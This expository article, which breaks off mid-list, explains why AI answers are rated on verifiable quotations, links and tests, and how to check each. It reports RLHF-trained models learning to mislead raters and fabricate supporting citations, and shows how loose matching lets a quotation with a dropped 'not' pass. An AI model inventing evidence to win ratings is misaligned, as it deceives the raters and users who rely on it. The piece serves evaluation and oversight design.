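# Verified quotations, working links and tests as required evidence in rated AI answers

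## What checkable evidence is and why raters are asked for it

Checkable evidence is material supplied with an answer that someone else can verify without trusting the answer's author. In AI answers, it is usually a quotation from a named source, a link or bibliographic reference, or a test that a computer can run. Developers ask for it because raters, the people and models that score answers, often cannot tell whether an answer is true by reading it. For example, a person with no medical training and ten minutes to spare cannot determine whether a paragraph on dialysis is correct, but can check whether a textbook contains a sentence quoted from it.

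Developers also use scores to train the next version of the system, and much of the case for checkable evidence depends on the effects of that training.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

OpenAI built WebGPT in 2021 on top of its language model GPT-3. It answered open-ended questions by searching the web, copying passages from pages and composing an answer from them. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) first trained it to imitate about 6,000 recorded sessions of people doing the same task. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons. For each one, a contractor read two answers to the same question, along with their references, and marked one as better or the two as equally good.

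A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. It reads a question and an answer with its references and returns a single number, $r$. Nakano and colleagues scaled the numbers so that the gap between two of them gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the rater should be equally likely to pick either one. A one-point lead means the rater should pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices, with a tie counting as half a win for each answer.

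The next step doesn't need raters. Developers can use reinforcement learning to gradually adjust the answering model so that answers with a high $r$ become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Or they can leave the model unchanged, generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest $r$. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, and they preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answer to that same baseline 58% of the time. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the answering model on human preferences directly. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) used one of these methods to train models on human labels for 6,000 sentences, which show which statements people think should have a citation.

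In this procedure, the truth of an answer affects its reward only through the rater's judgement. Suppose that raters cannot open any source, and that they prefer an answer with a quotation to the same answer without one 73% of the time (an illustrative figure). The reward model will then learn to add about a point for any quotation, real or invented. Real quotations have to be found, and for some claims none exists. The answering model can invent one for any claim, and it can fit the claim better than anything in print. Training the model to raise $r$ will therefore push it towards inventing quotations, even if nobody intends this.

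Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, argue more generally that when raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, training on their feedback produces models that merely sound truthful. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured a similar effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure described above. Human approval rose after training without a matching gain in correctness, and on programming tasks the rate at which people misjudged the output rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Models optimised for correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem seems to come more from the reward than from optimisation itself. The study covers persuasive wrong answers in general and did not isolate invented quotations.

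Whether raters reward evidence that only appears to support a claim depends a good deal on who they are. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public, who each chose between two AI answers to their own question. For some 800 conversations, a language model read the cited pages and labeled each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. In a statistical model of the votes, the number of supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and the number of irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. These are correlations, but they suggest that these voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

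Experts are better at checking citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed how researchers and doctoral-level annotators rated answers to scientific questions when they could consult the cited sources. These raters tended to prefer answers with fewer citations drawn from a wider range of sources. In the smaller of the two datasets, with 169 comparisons, they also penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. A one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches was associated with a 10.1 percentage point drop in the chance of winning. Four language models rated the same answers without being able to open the sources, and they showed no comparable penalty. When Hou and colleagues shuffled the web addresses in a reference list, so that titles pointed to the wrong pages, the models' preference for that answer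 fell by only 2 to 4 points, and the fall was significant for two of the four models.

The two studies differ in their questions, raters and methods, so comparing them cannot show why their results diverge. Still, invented support probably raises ratings most when the raters are laypeople in a hurry or models that cannot look anything up. Both kinds of rater are cheap enough to supply ratings in bulk.

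### What each kind of evidence takes off trust

A quotation lets the rater check an answer without trusting the model's memory of the source or reading the whole source. *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the system of the same name, which the AI laboratory DeepMind built to support its answers with quotations. When asked how often Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics, DeepMind's earlier model Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a sentence from Wikipedia that included the years 1932 and 1980. A rater who knows nothing about the Olympics can see from that sentence which answer to prefer, though they still have to trust Wikipedia.

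A link or reference saves the rater less work than a quotation does. The rater can confirm that the source exists and read it, but must still find the relevant passage, which in a forty-page report can take longer than the rater is paid to spend. If the reference has no link, the rater must first find the document.

An executable test is a small program that feeds inputs to a piece of code and compares the results with the expected ones. It suits claims about software, such as "this function sorts the list correctly", and some claims about calculations. A computer runs the test and reports pass or fail, so the rater doesn't have to take the author's word that the code works or know how to read it. The result applies only to the inputs in the test.

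Verified quotations, working links and tests all replace a hard judgement with an easier one. OpenAI explained in its announcement of WebGPT that claims can be technical, subjective or vague, which makes their accuracy very difficult to rate directly. It is easier to judge whether a reliable source supports a claim, and Nakano and colleagues add that this procedure is easier to specify. Raters therefore agree more often, and the reward model learns more from each comparison.

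According to the same announcement, citations make an answer seem authoritative, which can hide the basic errors that remain in it. A protocol that requires citations without checking any of them may therefore leave readers worse off than one that doesn't require them.

### Four questions to put to any piece of evidence

A claim, in what follows, is one statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself. For a claim with evidence attached, a rating protocol can ask four things:

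1. **Existence.** Is the quotation, page, reference or test result real? If it does not exist as presented, it is fabricated support.
2. **Support.** Is the real evidence sufficient for this claim?
3. **Fair selection.** Does it represent the evidence as a whole, or does the answer leave out genuine evidence against the claim? Leaving it out is cherry-picking.
4. **Truth.** Is the claim true?

In this example, the medicine, trials and quotations are all invented. A user asks whether Tolmer syrup helps with a cold, and the answer claims that it shortens a cold by two days.

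An answer might quote a report on the Eastfield trial as saying "Patients recovered two days sooner." If the report is real but doesn't contain that sentence, the quotation fails as evidence. A program that searches the report will detect this in well under a second.

Suppose the answer instead quoted a sentence that does appear in the Eastfield report: "Patients taking the syrup slept better from the second night." A text search would find the sentence, but it doesn't support the claim, because sleeping better is not the same as recovering sooner. A program that only matches text can't detect this, so someone has to read the sentence next to the claim.

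Next, the answer quotes a different study, the Westbury trial, which reported that patients taking the syrup recovered two days sooner than the control group. The quotation is genuine and supports the claim, but five larger trials found no difference, and the answer mentions none of them. It therefore fails on fair selection, and a rater who looks only at the answer and its quotation cannot know this because the other trials appear in neither.

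Now suppose that all six trials found a two-day benefit and the answer quotes all of them, so the selection is fair. But the syrup had a strong taste that the dummy syrup lacked, so patients knew which one they were taking. Those who took the real syrup reported feeling well earlier, although their infections lasted just as long as everyone else's. The claim is false, and checking the quotations more carefully won't reveal that, because every source contains the same mistake.

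Tests can go wrong at the same four places. An answer can include made-up output from a test that was never run. A real test can check a different function from the one the claim is about. An author can show the tests that passed and delete the ones that failed. And a program can pass every test anyone thought of and still break on an input nobody tried.

Each question on the list takes more work to answer than the one before, so most protocols begin at the top. But the questions don't strictly build on one another. A true claim can come with an invented quotation, and a protocol that credits only checkable evidence will give it no credit. This is sensible for training, because rewarding the invented quotation would also encourage the model to invent quotations for false claims. It can still look perverse to someone reading only that answer, which was right.

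### Where the practice comes from

The use of sources to help raters goes back to WebGPT in December 2021, though Nakano and colleagues credit the suggestion to Metzler and colleagues, who proposed it earlier that year. GopherCite followed in March 2022. WebGPT's raters compared whole answers that could draw on several references, whereas GopherCite attached one quotation to one short answer, and its developers measured how often the quotation was enough to support the answer. A separate line of work came from debate, in which two debaters argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The forerunner of this work is an experiment in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019). Programs picked the one sentence of a text that best supported an assigned answer, and people then answered from that sentence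 alone. On one set of exam questions, people chose a given wrong answer 15.8% of the time without seeing a sentence, and 31.1% of the time after reading a genuine sentence that one of the better programs had picked to support it.

Debate experiments in 2022 gave judges progressively less access to the text. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges excerpts, arguments and 90 seconds with the full story. Excerpts raised accuracy, but arguments did not. In the pilot for a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group had judges make their first two decisions without the story. Michael and colleagues, whose pilots began that autumn, withheld the story entirely. Their judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations,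 which the software highlighted to show they were verbatim. A round of debate could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. In this arrangement, called the hidden-passage task, verified quotations are the only part of the story the judge sees directly.

GopherCite's contribution to protocol design was to divide the checking of evidence between software and people. In the system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick et al., 2022), software guarantees that quotations are verbatim by letting the model quote only text from the source. People judge whether the quotation supports the answer, and their preferences train the reward model. The software guarantee saves raters time, and it also prevents errors that the reward model could not detect. To match what a user would see, the reward model received the answer and the quotation but never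 the full document, so it could not check the quotation for altered words.

These checks cover whether a quotation exists and supports the claim, but not whether it was selected fairly or whether the claim is true. Menick and colleagues list cherry-picked quotations among their method's limits and suggest an opposing debater as a possible remedy. They also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built to elicit common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but 22.2% were truthful and informative when judged against the facts. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted, word for word, a page that gives the company's slogan.

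## Checking that a quotation is real

A program can confirm that a quotation appears in its source with a text search, which requires no human judgment. The hard part is deciding which differences to allow, so that the program doesn't reject an accurate quotation over a curly apostrophe or accept one from which someone has removed the word "not".

### The procedure

Checking a quotation takes five steps:

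1. Extract the quotation and the name of its source from the answer. This requires an agreed format, because software cannot reliably guess where a quotation begins or which document it comes from.
2. Fetch the source, or the page or section that the answer cites.
3. Normalise both texts by removing differences that carry no meaning, such as capital letters, line breaks and the shape of quotation marks.
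4. Test whether the source contains the quotation as one unbroken stretch of text.
5. Label the quotation as verified or unverified, and show the rater the label.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a system of this kind for the hidden-passage task. Debaters put their quotations inside special tags. A program lowercased the quotation and the story, removed punctuation, looked for a direct match, and replaced the tags with new ones that meant "verified" or "unverified". Text in ordinary quotation marks stayed in the transcript unchecked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) addressed this by instructing the judge not to trust text in plain quotation marks or quotations tagged as unverified, but a judge could still believe them. A stricter protocol would delete every unverified quotation before the rater sees the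 answer, though it would also lose some honest ones that failed to match because of formatting.

A text search is a more dependable way to check a quotation than asking a language model whether it is accurate. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could spot legal citations that had been altered to point to the wrong page of the right case. GPT-5 spotted 55.5% of them. Most of these citations came with a verbatim quotation, and in 92% of the ones GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page. Searching that page would have caught them. Searching the whole case probably wouldn't have, since the words were presumably still on the page that the original citation gave. The program should therefore search the smallest part of the source that the answer names.

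### Which differences to forgive

Normalising matters more for some models than for others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 language models 222 clinical questions and told them to back every claim with words copied from medical guidelines. Of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller models, 44.8% matched character for character and another 23.9% matched after normalising, so a check that allowed only exact matches would have rejected almost a quarter of them over formatting. For the larger Claude Opus 5, 99.5% matched exactly and 0.5% matched after normalising.

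Normalising can also remove differences that carry meaning. Removing all punctuation does little harm in a short story, but in a medical text it turns "1.5 mg" into "15 mg", so a quotation that multiplies the dose by ten will pass. The program should keep decimal points and minus signs. It should also compare whole words, because a plain search for "effective in children" also matches "ineffective in children".

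**Ellipses.** Lawyers often quote the opening words of a provision and then jump to the subparagraph that applies. The language model that wrote questions for *GRACE* (2026), a dataset on Canadian law, often did the same. Its developers noticed that a simple search would flag these valid quotations as fabricated. They added a label, "assembled", for quotations whose fragments all occur word for word in the act, and threw out questions if any fragment was missing from it.

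That label needs more conditions before a rater can rely on it. Suppose a report contains the sentence "The syrup did not shorten colds." The quotation "The syrup did [...] shorten colds" reverses the meaning using only genuine fragments. A program can require the fragments to appear in the same order and close together, but this quotation would still pass. Requiring longer fragments would catch it, though not every case like it. Showing the rater the omitted words, which the program has already located, is better.

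**Scanning errors.** Software that reads scanned pages may turn "modern" into "modem", and an accurate quotation will then fail. Developers often respond with fuzzy matching, which accepts text that is similar enough. One common measure, which *OpenNovelty* (2026) uses to check quotations from research papers, is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching words (or punctuation marks) and $T$ is the total number in both texts. Take the invented sentence "The drug did not reduce deaths in patients over sixty", which has ten words. If a scanning error changes one word, nine words match out of a total of twenty, and the similarity is 0.90. If the quotation leaves out "not", nine words match out of nineteen, and the similarity is 0.95. Any threshold that forgives the scanning error will also accept the quotation that reverses the finding.

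Real thresholds are loose enough for this to happen. *mimeo* (2026), a program that turns experts' public statements into instructions for AI agents, accepts a similarity of 0.82. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) allows edits of up to 15% of the text's length, with a maximum of ten words or word pieces. Dropping a "not" from a nine-word quotation changes only 11% of it. However, the paper uses the match to find the corresponding passage in the source, which is the safer use of fuzzy matching because the program can then show the rater the source's wording instead of the model's.

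A label's name may also be misleading. Code in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels a quotation "exact" if its similarity to an entire passage is at least 0.8. A 60-character quotation copied perfectly from a 600-character passage can score no more than 0.18, so the code labels it "inaccurate". A copy of the whole passage with several words changed can count as "exact".

**Translations.** Even an accurate translation will not match a source in another language, so the answer also has to include the original wording for the program to check. The translation is a claim about what that wording means, and a rater who doesn't read the language will need help from someone who does to check it.

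Very short quotations match too easily to prove anything, since words like "did not" occur in nearly every report. For this reason, mimeo accepts any quotation of fewer than 20 characters without checking it, so an invented "not significant" (15 characters) would pass. A protocol can instead label these quotations "too short to check" and ask for the full sentence.

### Checking afterwards or constraining the model

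Checking quotations after writing works for any author, including a person or a model whose inner workings the developer can't reach. But it leaves the author free to invent quotations, so the effort it takes depends on how often they do. In the clinical study, between 66.2% and 100% of each model's quotations passed, and 11 of the 14 models reached at least 94%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were favourable, because they had a language model generate the questions from the guidelines and so knew the sources contained the answers. Another favourable condition was that nobody was rewarding the models for persuading a rater.

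Constrained decoding stops the model from writing a false quotation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scores every possible token before choosing the next one, and software can block some of them. GopherCite's answers followed a fixed template of claim, document title and quotation, with a marker at the start and end of each part. For a question about a cartoon series, for example, the claim was "A Great Dane dog", the title was "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation included the phrase "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo".

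The markers determined which rule the software applied. GopherCite could use any token in the claim. The title had to match the title of a document the model had received. Inside the quotation, the software allowed only tokens that continued a passage from those documents, started a new quotation or ended the current one.

This order means that the constraint has no influence on the claim. For a question $q$ and a set of documents $c$, Menick and colleagues write the probability of an answer with its evidence as

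$$P(\text{answer}, \text{evidence} \mid q, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, c) \times P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer}, q, c)$$

The model first commits to an answer and then looks for a quotation to go with it. Blocking tokens changes only the second factor.

Without constrained decoding, the fine-tuned model produced verbatim quotations about 75% of the time on questions held back from training. A correct implementation of constrained decoding guarantees a verbatim quotation. Menick and colleagues still had to penalize answers with a wrong quotation, a wrong title or a very short quotation during reinforcement learning, because their constraint software was an unfinished prototype. Developers who can constrain a model should therefore keep the text search as well, since it takes almost no compute and tests whether the constraint works.

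### Searching a large trusted corpus

Both methods need a named source. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduces Quote-Tuning, which instead checks whether the wording of an answer occurs anywhere in a large collection of trusted text, in this case Wikipedia. The model sees no documents while it answers and has to reproduce passages it memorised in training.

Searching all of Wikipedia for every phrase would be slow, so the method uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which strings a collection contains. The filter is a long row of bits, all starting at 0. To store a 25-character string, the program uses several fixed formulas to convert it into positions in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a new string, the program checks the bits at its positions. If any bit is 0, the string is not in the collection. If every bit is 1, the string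 is very probably there, although other strings may have set the same bits by coincidence. The filter doesn't record where a string came from, so a rater can't use it to find the source article.

The score of an answer is the share of its 25-character strings that pass this test:

$$\text{QUIP} = \frac{\text{number of 25-character strings found in the corpus}}{\text{number of 25-character strings in the answer}}$$

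A 200-character answer contains 176 overlapping 25-character strings. If it copies Wikipedia exactly, it scores 100%. Changing one letter in the middle normally stops the 25 strings that include it from matching and reduces the score to 86%.

Zhang, Marone and colleagues used this score in place of human ratings. They had a model write several answers to each question, then paired a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length. Training on these pairs made the model more likely to produce answers like the higher-scoring one. For a version of Meta's Llama 2, the average score rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on the kind of question used in training and from 26.8% to 41.4% on questions from a different dataset. When the task was to continue a Wikipedia passage, the score rose from 25.7% to 59.2%.

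The gains show that an automatic check for quoted text can serve as a reward signal. But the check rewards the amount of copied text, and its score does not distinguish many short fragments from a few long quotations, which Zhang, Marone and colleagues list as a limitation. When asked who had won the most MVP awards in American basketball, the tuned model correctly wrote that Kareem Abdul-Jabbar "has won the award a record six times". It would have scored about as well if it had written the same words about Michael Jordan. The model improved on TruthfulQA, where its combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 46.6 to 51.5. Wikipedia's reliability probably contributed to that improvement, and a less reliable collection might not have the same effect.

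### What a match does not buy

Menick and colleagues also tested Gopher before any fine-tuning, on 121 questions that asked for explanations. They compared two ways of giving its answers a genuine quotation. In the first, Gopher had a few examples in its prompt and wrote its own quotation under the constraint. Raters found the answer both plausible and supported by the quotation on only 20.7% of questions. In the second, Gopher wrote only the answer, and a program then picked the sentences that shared the most words with the answer in the same order. This raised the figure to 42.1%.

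The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the program picked from eight search results and its excerpts were two sentences longer than the answer. Even so, every quotation in the 20.7% condition was supposed to be verbatim, and most of the answers failed. The constraint may also hide some failures. If a model starts to invent a quotation, the blocked tokens force it to continue with whatever genuine text fits the words so far. The result may be a real sentence that has nothing to do with the claim. A later check that the quotation is real won't catch this, although it would have caught an invented quotation.

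Newer models quote far more accurately, but their verified quotations still often fail to fully support their claims. In the clinical study, Claude Opus 5 attached a verified quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but a model acting as rater judged only 37.1% of the claims fully supported. GPT-5 mini had almost the same share of claims with verified quotations, 99.1%, but 78.3% were fully supported. The share of quotations that pass a text search is therefore a poor guide to how many claims they support. Opus 5's claims mostly fell short because they included details that the quotation didn't cover. For instance, one answer advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation supported only the use of aspirin, not when to start it.

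### What AI developers offer

Some developers now sell quotation features that use another method, in which the model points to a passage and software copies it. The programmer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with an earlier version, called Deterministic Quoting. Anthropic's *Citations* is the documentation for one such feature of its Claude models. Software divides the supplied documents into sentences, the model cites some of them, and the software extracts their text. Anthropic guarantees that each citation is a valid pointer to a supplied document. In plain text documents, the feature never cites less than a sentence, which rules out most quotations too short to mean anything. Developers can instead divide a document into their own pieces, which can be shorter than a sentence.

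Anthropic's guarantee covers only the extracted text. It doesn't ensure that Claude chose the right sentence, and any quotation that Claude writes in the body of its answer still has to be searched for in the source. The feature doesn't work on scanned documents without readable text. Anthropic also doesn't promise a citation for every field when Claude fills in a set of them, so developers should check that each field has one.

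OpenAI and Google return less to check. In *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?*, a developer posting as axelrothing showed a citation from OpenAI's API that gave a file's name, identifier and a position, but no quoted text. Sample code in OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* can read line numbers from a model's citations, which would let a developer fetch the cited lines. The start and end positions in Google Cloud's *Annotation* mark the part of the answer that Google attributes to a source, so someone still has to find the supporting passage in the source.

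## Checking that links and references exist

A program can test a link by requesting the page, but a failed request doesn't prove that the model invented the link, because real pages also disappear. The program therefore also has to check whether a missing page ever existed. A reference without a link takes more work to check, because the program first has to find a record to compare it with.

### The link check

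Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, introduce urlhealth, an 83-line program that checks a link in four steps:

1. Request the page. The program first asks only for the page's headers, which is quick, and requests the whole page if necessary.
2. Read the status code, the three-digit number with which a web server reports the outcome. A 200 means success, and a 404 means that the server found nothing at that address.
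3. After a 404, look for a saved copy of any date in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages.
4. Label the link.

The last column below suggests what a rating protocol can do with each label.

| Server's response | Archived copy | Label | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | not checked | live | go on to the support check |
| 404 | found | dead but once real | show the rater the archived copy |
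| 404 | none | probably invented | give no credit |
| any other code, or no connection | not checked | unknown | ask a person to open the link |

The archive lookup protects answers that cite real pages that have since gone offline. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. A protocol that treated every dead link as invented would penalise models for citing older sources.

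A live link only shows that the server returned something. Some sites send a 200 (success) status with a "page not found" notice, or redirect every wrong address to their home page, so an invented link to such a site will pass the check. Comparing the page's title with the title in the answer catches many of these cases, but it doesn't establish whether the page supports the claim.

### How often models invent links

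Rao and colleagues applied a broader version of this check to commercial systems. They counted a link as non-resolving if the connection failed or the server returned any error code except 403 (access refused). They then searched the archive for every non-resolving link.

Some of the answers came from DRBench, a 2025 benchmark of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Rao and colleagues analysed ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They report 53,090 links in total, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably includes systems they left out of the analysis.

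Depending on the system, between 5.4% and 18.5% of links did not resolve. Between 3.0% and 13.3% also had no archived copy, so the systems had apparently invented them.

| Systems | Links | Apparently invented | Dead but once real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's research agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Eight search-augmented models, pooled | 7,839 | 4.8% | 2.0% |

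Research agents search and read in many steps before writing a long report, whereas search-augmented models answer a single query with the help of a web search. Together, Google's and OpenAI's research agents had apparently invented 10.7% of their links, more than twice the rate of the search-augmented models. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the search-augmented average, so Google's accounts for the whole difference. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about research agents in general.

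Most of the failing links from OpenAI's agent had once worked, which suggests that it took them from an outdated search index. But none of the roughly 110 failing links from four of OpenAI's search-augmented models had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models generated the addresses rather than taking them from search results, though they could not inspect the systems to confirm it. Developers can prevent made-up links by letting a model cite only pages it has opened, as WebGPT did, just as constrained decoding prevents made-up quotations.

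Rao and colleagues also tested three newer models on ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Of 168,021 links, 8.2% did not resolve. The rate varied widely by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare. These links came from the search data that each developer's software returned, not from the text of the answers, so some of the failures may be outdated search results that the answers never used. The range of 3% to 13% for invented links comes from DRBench alone.

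Systems that gave more links did not give more reliable ones. In the DRBench analysis, Google's agent gave the most links, 113 per question, and had the highest share of apparently invented ones. On ExpertQA, GPT-5.1 returned 46 links per question and 8.5% of them failed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 11 and 4.2% failed. Awarding points for the number of links would have favoured the less reliable system in both cases.

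### Letting models check their own links

Rao and colleagues then gave the three newer models access to urlhealth while they answered 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The models could check their links, replace the bad ones and check again. The share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Rao and colleagues report that 0.6% of the links in GPT-5.1's final answers failed to resolve. They also report that 1.8% of its links were probably invented. This figure is higher because it seems to be a share of all the links GPT-5.1 proposed, apparently including those it dropped after checking them. Another 0.6% of the proposed links were dead but had once been real, so 2.4% of the proposed links failed in total.

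This explanation also fits Gemini, for which 0.7% of proposed links and 0.1% of final links failed. It fits Claude less well, because dropping bad links should lower the failure rate, but Claude's was 0.5% for proposed links and 0.8% for final ones. GPT-5.1's starting rate of 16.0% is almost twice its rate on the full question set. The tool probably did remove most of the bad links, but the reported reductions, from 6-fold to 79-fold, are too precise to rely on.

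A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, benefited less. It called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, for up to 14 rounds on a question, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers did not work. A protocol can avoid this problem by running the check itself and removing flagged links before a rater sees the answer.

### Links that the check cannot classify

Even with the tool, between 10% and 20% of each model's links remained unknown. Many were on sites that block automated visitors, particularly academic publishers' sites. Rao and colleagues used software that loads pages like an ordinary browser to open a sample of 600 unknown links from the earlier ExpertQA run. Of these, 32% showed the page, 57% led to a paywall or another block on a working site, and 11% were dead.

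Rao and colleagues count the blocked links as "not dead", but a block doesn't show that the page exists. A site may block a program before looking for the page, so an invented address on a publisher's site can get the same response as a real one. For academic papers, the program can look up the title or identifier instead.

How a study counts links to sites that limit automated requests can change its results considerably. Reddit, one such site, accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links on ExpertQA. Rao and colleagues counted all the Reddit links as live after checking some by hand. If they had counted them all as failures, the share of the model's links that did not resolve would have been 26.7% instead of 8.5%.

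Rao and colleagues also call their rate of invented links a lower bound, partly because they excluded links that returned a 403, some of which may be invented. But gaps in the archive can raise the rate, because a real page that vanished before anyone archived it looks invented. They acknowledge this in a footnote, yet elsewhere they claim that the gaps make invented links look real. Their rate could therefore be too high or too low. In a rating protocol, an honest answer will sometimes lose credit because of the same gaps. Saving a copy of each page when the model cites it avoids this.

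### References without a link

Invented references now regularly get past lawyers, authors and peer reviewers. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about invented material, mostly ones where the court found or implied that a party had relied on it. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly number fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 376 in the third quarter, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI models and tools. In scientific papers, the problem was still growing at the last count. *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026) describes an audit of 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing, in which the share with at least one invented reference rose from 1 in 1,600 in 2023 to 1 in 435 in early 2026.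 Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026, *HalluCitation Matters*) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent event. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references in 53 papers that NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted after three to five expert reviewers had assessed each one.

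To check a reference automatically, a program splits it into fields and compares them with a publication record. CiteAudit, first released in February 2026, is a system of this kind. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, define a reference as real only if a record exists and every field is consistent with it:

$$S = \prod_{k} \mathbb{1}[\text{field } k \text{ is consistent with the record}]$$

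Here $k$ runs over the title, authors, identifier or web address, venue and year. Each factor is 1 if the field is consistent and 0 if it isn't, so one inconsistent field makes $S$ zero.

CiteAudit requires the title of an academic work to match the record word for word, apart from capitals, punctuation, spacing and hyphens. If an answer cited "Taste masking in children's cough syrups" and the record had "paediatric" instead of "children's", for example, CiteAudit would label the reference fake. It is less strict about authors and dates. It accepts initials and shortened author lists if the surnames agree, and the year can differ by up to two when a preprint later appears in a journal. A mention in another paper's bibliography doesn't count as a record, which matters because authors can copy invented references from one another.

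CiteAudit runs its quickest checks first. One model extracts each reference's fields from the paper, and the system compares them with references it has already verified. If it finds no close match, it searches the web, and a second model compares the results with the reference. It runs a slower search of scholarly databases only for references that are still unresolved.

The system accepts a reference without a search if its similarity to a verified one is above 0.92, on a scale where identical references score 1. A reference with one wrong author might score that high, so this shortcut has the same weakness as fuzzy matching of quotations. The instructions that Shi and colleagues publish for the comparing model are also looser than their formula, because they require only the title and authors to match and don't include the identifier. Anyone copying this design should add a separate lookup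 to confirm that the identifier belongs to the cited work.

Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit on 2,500 references that they had altered and 3,586 genuine ones, and it classified 96.6% correctly. On references from real manuscripts, its accuracy was 94.9%. Rao and colleagues cite a lower figure, 90%, from an earlier version of the paper. CiteAudit caught 444 of the 467 fake references in the manuscript set, but it also flagged 149 of the 2,889 genuine ones.

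General-purpose models were less dependable. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in the altered set but 48% of those from real manuscripts. Shi and colleagues found that such models do not reliably search even when told to, so the protocol should run the search itself and give the model the results.

Because most references are genuine, CiteAudit's false alarms can outnumber its correct flags even at a low error rate. If 100 of 10,000 references were fake, then at the rates above CiteAudit would catch 95 of them and also flag about 510 genuine references, so more than four-fifths of its flags would be wrong. Any study that uses such flags to estimate how many references are fabricated has to correct for the false alarms.

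A narrower test produces far fewer false alarms. The audit of 500,000 papers checked only references with a DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, and flagged a reference only if its title could not be found in online databases. It flagged 1,135 of 21.6 million references, and experts who reviewed 400 of those flagged confirmed 85.8% as fabricated. This test misses real titles with the wrong authors and invented references without a DOI. For rating, it makes sense to withhold credit automatically when no such work can be found, and to show the rater the closest record when only some details are wrong.

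Court decisions have standard citations, which makes them easier to look up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit. The tool checks citations against a database of more than 18 million and flags those it can't find.

A publication can be fake even if its identifier works and its record matches the reference. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* reports on a preliminary study that found 1,655 records of works by authors who apparently never existed, in journals that don't exist either. The records had reached DataCite, an organisation that registers DOIs, so a program that compares a reference only with its DOI record would accept them. Checking whether the journal exists in a source other than the DOI record would expose these works.

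## Judging whether the evidence supports the claim

A program can confirm that a quotation or page exists, but someone still has to decide whether it is enough to support the claim. People disagree about this judgement, called the support check, more than one might expect. When Menick and colleagues had 100 people rate 20 pairs of answers, only 24 of the people agreed with the researchers often enough to join the pool of raters.

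### Instructions for the rater

A rater can carry out the support check in six steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. "The bridge opened in 1931 and is 240 metres long" contains two.
2. Before looking at the evidence, make sure that each claim is clear. If you can't tell what "it" or "the company" refers to, mark the claim as unclear and move on.
3. Read the evidence supplied for the claim, and don't look anything else up.
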